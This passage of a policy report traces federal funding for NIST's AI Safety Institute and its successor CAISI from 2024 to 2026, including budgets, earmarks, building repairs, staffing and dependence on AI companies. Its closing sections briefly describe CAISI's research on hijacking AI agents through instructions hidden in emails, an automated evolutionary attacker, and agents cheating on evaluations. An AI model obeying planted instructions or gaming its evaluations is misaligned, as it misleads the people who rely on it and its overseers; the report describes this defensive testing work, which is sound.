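But protecting AI from cuts did not free enough money to build a new institute. NIST told Congress that the cut had left it unable to increase its investment in emerging technologies. It also urgently needed money for the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of software flaws used by security teams worldwide, because early in 2024 it had fallen behind in processing entries. NIST found up to $8.5 million a year for this in its research budget, more than it was then spending on AISI. If the $6 million was a full-year figure, NIST's lack of spare money limited the institute, not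 the $10 million ceiling.

The link between repairs and AI is much weaker. The House CJS Subcommittee and its Senate counterpart fund both from the same sum, so spending more on repairs could in principle leave less for AI. But funding for both repairs and NIST's own research fell in fiscal 2024, and nothing suggests that appropriators cut one to pay for the other.

In July 2024 AISI received $10 million from outside this budget, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The money came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which a board of federal officials uses to pay for agencies' technology projects. The award was larger than the figure Locascio had given two months earlier for NIST's spending on AISI. She said it would "build the foundation" of the institute and speed up its work on testing. In return, AISI was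 to give other federal agencies tools and advice for using AI safely.

FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reports that Haley Stevens, who had asked House appropriators for $10 million for AISI, welcomed the award but said that investing in AI safety "requires consistent and sufficient appropriations." Her concern was reasonable because a one-time award can pay for software, contractors and temporary staff, but an agency takes a risk if it hires permanent employees with money that will run out. The Technology Modernization Fund also releases its money in stages. Its project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, shows that NIST had received the full $10 million and committed about $6.2 million of it, with no delays to the project.

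Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly for CSIS, put the UK institute's budget at £50 million a year, or about $65 million, which is almost eleven times the $6 million NIST was spending in May. He said the institute had already hired dozens of technical staff. Even if AISI had spent the whole $10 million award in a single year on top of the $6 million, it would have had only a quarter as much as the UK institute.

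The comparison is rough. Allen gave the figure as his understanding, and AISI could call on NIST's existing AI researchers, whose salaries may not be included in the $6 million. The two institutes also tested Claude and o1 together, so AISI benefited from British spending. Still, the gap is so large that AISI probably could have used more money. NIST asked for $40.1 million for the institute for fiscal 2025, which would have brought it much closer to the British level.

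Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* pointed out that AISI, in its report on one of its evaluations, acknowledged that limited time and resources had constrained the work. This is the most direct evidence that any shortage affected AI evaluation in 2024, but it does not show how much of the shortage was money and how much was time with the model, which depended on the companies.

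### Reliance on AI companies

In December 2023 WIRED reported that some members of Congress feared NIST would have to rely heavily on expertise from private AI companies, which had their own interest in how the standards turned out. The worry is reasonable, because an agency that cannot afford its own experts may have to use experts from the firms it is supposed to examine. The problem persisted two years later, when CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies.

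AISI did work closely with industry. Its consortium of about 280 organizations included the leading developers, along with universities, civil society groups and firms in health care and finance. Kelly said that AISI used its members' expertise to improve its guidance and evaluations. NIST has used such consortia for decades, and taking advice from companies is different from having them pay for or staff a test. When NIST announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it described access to models and joint research but did not mention money, staff or computers from either company.

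AISI could also draw on experts from other agencies through a taskforce on AI and national security, which the Commerce Department announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its specialists came from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. These agencies knew more about weapons and cyberattacks than most AI companies did.

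AISI clearly depended on the companies for access to their models, since it was not a regulator and the agreements were voluntary. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, both by US AISI and UK AISI, describe testing "during a limited period" before release. More money would have let AISI do more in that period, by running more tests at once or preparing them in advance. But neither a larger budget nor building repairs would have obliged a company to hand over its model earlier.

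The report on Claude gives no sign that AISI went easy on the model's developer, though a tester that needs a company's goodwill for access may be tempted to. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter rules, used AISI's published results to argue that the model combined dangerous capabilities with weak safeguards. This is only one case, and it came early in AISI's relationship with the company.

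In December 2024, groups representing Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other companies were also pressing Congress to fund AISI and make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). They may have valued the testing, or preferred a voluntary partner to a regulator. The public money they sought would have made AISI less dependent on them.

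There is direct evidence that AISI relied on companies for access, but no evidence that it relied on them for staff or computing, or that their influence changed a result.

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a remedy for NIST's shortages that could have made the question of independence harder. It wanted Congress to create a NIST foundation, a nonprofit that would raise private money for the agency's work. The model was a similar foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had raised $2.2 billion since 1995. For AI, the proposal drew on a June 2024 paper by the Institute for Progress, another think tank. A foundation could pay for fellowships that compete with company salaries, fund rapid evaluations of new AI systems, and run large prize competitions for better benchmarks. It could also avoid some purchasing rules that slow NIST down, although the proposal's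 evidence for those delays was a 2005 inspector general's report.

The federation acknowledged the risk of donor influence. The National Football League had allegedly tried to affect the choice of researchers for a brain-injury study it was funding through the foundation for the National Institutes of Health, and Coca-Cola had given money to the CDC's foundation for research on obesity and diet. To prevent such conflicts at NIST, the federation proposed denying donors any say over projects and barring anonymous gifts. A foundation with those rules might have helped AISI hire, but donors could still have favored some subjects by choosing what to fund. The House Science Committee approved a bill to create a NIST foundation, FedScoop reported.

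## Staff cuts, a new name and larger earmarks, 2025 to 2026

AISI ended 2024 with a one-time grant and a request for $40.1 million that Congress never acted on. In March 2025 Congress dropped its unfinished bills for the fiscal year, including the House's, and passed a continuing resolution that ran until the end of September. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that NIST's laboratory programs got $857.2 million and its repairs $87.8 million, the same as in 2024. The resolution left out the $303 million of earmarks.

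NIST's own work gained no money when the earmarks disappeared in 2025. This is only limited evidence that earmarks don't take money from the agency, because under a continuing resolution nobody was deciding where the freed money should go.

### Staff cuts and unspent AI money

In February 2025, a month after President Donald Trump took office, news outlets reported a plan to dismiss NIST's probationary staff, who are mostly recent hires with few job protections. AISI was barely a year old, so the plan threatened it more than the older laboratories.

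NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists 2,675 positions in the research account in fiscal 2025 and 2,450 in fiscal 2026, a drop of 8 percent. It does not separate dismissals from resignations and retirements. Many of the lost positions were probably already empty, since staff did the work of 2,218 full-time employees in 2025 and NIST expected that number to rise slightly in 2026. AI positions rose from 81 to 93.

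NIST committed only $38.2 million, or three-quarters, of the $51 million it had for AI in 2025. Its quantum and biotechnology programs each committed at least 97 percent of their funds. NIST carried the rest of the AI money over and planned to commit $70 million to AI in 2026, more than that year's $56 million in new funding.

The submission does not explain the gap. Vacancies account for some of it, since NIST's 81 AI positions produced only 67 full-time years of work. The figures also cover all of NIST's AI research, and the agency created these budget categories for its 2027 request, so it may have reconstructed the $51 million figure later. Even so, the uncommitted $12.8 million was more than Congress had allowed for all of AISI in 2024. A shortage of appropriations was therefore probably not the main limit on NIST's AI work that year.

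In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed at NIST.

### The fiscal 2026 budget

For fiscal 2026 the White House requested $831.9 million for NIST, 28 percent less than in 2025. It wanted to cut laboratory programs by $150 million and end federal support for the Hollings Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise small manufacturers. Funding for repairs would have stayed at $87.8 million.

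The House CJS Subcommittee rejected the overall cut in July 2025. Its bill provided $1.28 billion, according to MeriTalk, including $980 million for the research account and nearly $88 million for construction. The whole increase over 2025, about $123 million, was in the research account, with none for construction. Because the research account also holds earmarks, the bill may have done little for NIST's own laboratories.

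The Senate proposed $128 million for repairs, and the final act kept that figure, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. The House passed the act 397 to 28 on January 8, 2026, as recorded in fedbudgetguy's online budget tracker, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. Trump signed it on January 23, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026).

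NIST's total funding rose by $690 million, to $1.847 billion, but earmarks made up $663 million of the increase. Laboratory programs lost $13.3 million and repairs gained $40.2 million. The Senate committee's summary listed $1.25 billion for research in fields such as AI and quantum science, but almost a third of that was earmarks.

NIST's laboratories and repairs together received $945 million in 2024, $945 million in 2025 and $972 million in 2026. Earmarks in those years were $303 million, zero and $663 million. Congress seems to have added the earmarks on top of a nearly fixed budget for NIST, but they still show what members were willing to pay for. Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy, lists a bioscience center at the University of Louisville and a cancer center at the University of Kansas among the buildings that NIST's construction account paid for in 2026. Congress gave NIST nothing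 that year for major renovation of its own campuses.

NIST now has a separate office for these grants, described in NIST's *Congressionally Identified Project Program (CIPP)* (2026). The budget submission also sets aside about $2.6 million, or 1 percent of the construction earmarks, to administer them. This partly addresses the National Academies' complaint that NIST had to do the work without overhead money.

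The explanatory statement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, required at least $55 million for AI, including "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI efforts through CAISI. Two years earlier, Congress had also provided "up to" $10 million for AISI. NIST puts CAISI's 2026 budget at $11 million.

The table gives NIST's figures in millions of dollars, taken from Gates and Szakal and the budget submission. A dash means that these sources give no separate amount for AISI or CAISI.

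| | 2024 act | 2025 full-year resolution | 2026 request | 2026 act | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks, research | 222.8 | 0 | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| Earmarks, construction | 80.2 | 0 | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Repairs at NIST | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Major renovation at NIST | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
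| AISI or CAISI (part of laboratory programs) | up to 10 | – | – | 11 | 27 | – |
| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST total | 1,460.0 | 1,156.9 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |

### Three proposals for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the White House again asked for deep cuts at NIST, but this time with a large increase for CAISI. Funding for laboratory programs would fall by $114.7 million, with quantum science and biotechnology each losing about a third of their budgets. Funding for AI would rise by $17 million, to $73 million.

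Official documents differ slightly on CAISI's share. In their June update, Gates and Szakal assigned the whole $17 million to the center, which would raise its funding from $11 million to $28 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) splits the $17 million into $16.053 million for CAISI and $947,000 for general cost adjustments. That would give CAISI $27 million, matching the budget submission. Either amount would be well below the $40.1 million NIST requested for AISI in fiscal 2025.

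The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill 32 to 28 on May 13, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill kept the manufacturing centers but cut laboratory programs by 14 percent from 2026, to $725.4 million, while its overall spending fell by less than 1 percent. House Appropriations Committee Democrats pointed out that the laboratory figure was $4 million less than even the White House had requested.

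The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) offers better evidence that earmarks compete with NIST's laboratories. It sets the research account at exactly $1 billion and reserves $274.6 million of that for outside projects. The round number suggests that members chose a total first and then took the earmarks out of it, though the committee may have worked the other way around. The bill provides $87.8 million for construction, all of it for NIST, and does not name an amount for CAISI.

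The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its text much later, on November 12. The text is marked as a draft "in preparation for markup," the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST, without separate figures for repairs or CAISI. If that total excludes earmarks, NIST's own programs would get more than the $1.025 billion in the House bill and somewhat less than the $1.184 billion they received in 2026. If it includes earmarks, those programs would get less than $1.1 billion.

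NIST began the fiscal year on a continuing resolution that expires on December 11. Negotiations were still under way on November 19, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Congress has to agree on a budget by the December deadline or pass another stopgap, and CAISI is unlikely to get its increase until a budget passes.

### Repairs since 2025

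The $128 million for repairs in 2026 was the most since 2023 and within the range the National Academies had recommended for stopping further decay. About $57 million of it goes to recurring costs, according to Gates and Szakal. That leaves about $71 million for roofs, outer walls, structural repairs and utilities. NIST planned to start modernizing the central utility plant in Gaithersburg, for which it had requested $50 million in fiscal 2024. In Boulder it planned to replace two chillers and install heat exchangers in Building 1, where the prize-winning entanglement experiment took place.

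NIST's last published total for the maintenance backlog was over $1.1 billion, for fiscal 2023. The 2027 submission mentions the backlog but gives no new total. Even if nothing else broke and prices stayed the same, spending all $71 million on overdue repairs every year would take more than 15 years to clear a $1.1 billion backlog.

Both the White House and the House would return repairs to $87.8 million in 2027. After $53.8 million of operating costs, $33.9 million would be left, enough to clear the backlog in about 32 years on the same assumptions. NIST said it would delay lower-priority projects and stretch others over a longer period. It listed six uses for the money:

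- $8.6 million for building automation in the Advanced Measurement Laboratory, a high-precision complex completed in 2004
- $7.7 million for heating, ventilation and air conditioning
- $5.5 million for emergency repairs
- $5.5 million for elevators
- $4.0 million for roofs, waterproofing and other work on building exteriors
- $2.6 million for fire alarms and other safety work

The computer network upgrade that Locascio requested in 2024, partly for AI, is not on this list or among the projects that Gates and Szakal named for 2026. NIST may be paying for network work from other funds, but it did not include the upgrade among its most pressing repairs.

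NIST also has little repair money in reserve. At the end of fiscal 2025, its entire construction account held $16.6 million. Early in 2024, NIST had $57.4 million for repairs alone. Unlike the AI program, the facilities office was spending its money about as fast as Congress provided it.

### What CAISI does

In July 2025 the White House released America's AI Action Plan, which names NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. NIST (2026) described CAISI's role in those actions to its outside advisers on March 27, 2026. The center evaluates American and foreign models, tests them for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and writes guidelines for other evaluators. It also tracks AI competition between the United States and China and promotes the adoption of American systems.

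Much of this continues AISI's work. CAISI still has access agreements with leading AI companies, under which the companies waive their terms of service so that CAISI staff can try to break through a model's safeguards. CAISI also still leads the taskforce of federal agencies that AISI set up. The industry consortium has grown slightly, to more than 290 organizations.

The action plan's political instructions are new. The plan asks NIST to test Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework. CAISI has published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and a separate analysis of how they repeat official Chinese narratives.

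The institute's most technical work is on AI agents, models that use software to carry out tasks. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. To study this, the institute built a copy of an office software suite and had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files. It published its first results in January 2025, before the name change, and released the improved testing code.

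CAISI later built an automated attacker that uses an evolutionary method, varying its attacks and keeping the ones that work best. CAISI measures a model's security by how much effort is needed to break it. It found that standard security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are against an attacker who adapts, and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable than American ones. Because the center has a mandate to promote American AI, that comparison would be more convincing if outside researchers repeated it.

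CAISI also studied how agents cheat on evaluations. By March 2026 it had released draft guidelines on automated evaluations, along with publications on statistical methods and on monitoring AI systems after release. Its request for public comments on agent security drew about 400 responses. That is a lot for a center with an $11 million budget, and CAISI produced this work during years when NIST received no money for major renovation.

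### People, money and authority

NIST's budget submission gives no separate headcount for CAISI, but the budget sets a rough limit. Pay and benefits average about $238,000 per full-time employee in the part of NIST that covers AI, quantum science and biotechnology. At that rate, $11 million would pay for about 46 people, with nothing left for computing or contracts. The actual number could be higher if CAISI used money carried over from 2025 or staff borrowed from other agencies.

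The 2027 request would add 34 positions, including AI evaluation scientists, research engineers and two specialists in offensive cyber operations. NIST budgeted salaries of about $144,000 to $169,000 for most of them and assumed the posts would be vacant for a quarter of the first year. Salaries and benefits would take about $5 million of the $16 million increase. Much of the rest would pay for research contracts, other services, equipment, communications and utilities. None of the increase is for constructing or maintaining buildings.

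NIST's own targets are the best argument for more money. With the increase, CAISI aims to publish eight evaluation reports on leading models in 2027 and ten in 2028, compared with four each year without it. NIST has a reason to promise a large effect because it is asking for money, and the increase would also fund work that does not appear in published reports. Still, these targets connect funding to the amount of AI testing more directly than anything NIST published in 2024.

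More money will help CAISI only if it can hire the people it needs. In March NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. That question and the unspent AI money from 2025 suggest that hiring is a separate problem from the size of the budget. NIST did not ask whether the condition of its buildings was deterring candidates, and its case for CAISI's budget increase does not mention the buildings.

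In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who had supported early funding for AISI. The bill would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A commerce secretary renamed the institute in 2025 without such a law, and a later one could reorganize it again. A statute would make that harder, but it would not itself provide money or require companies to submit their models for testing.
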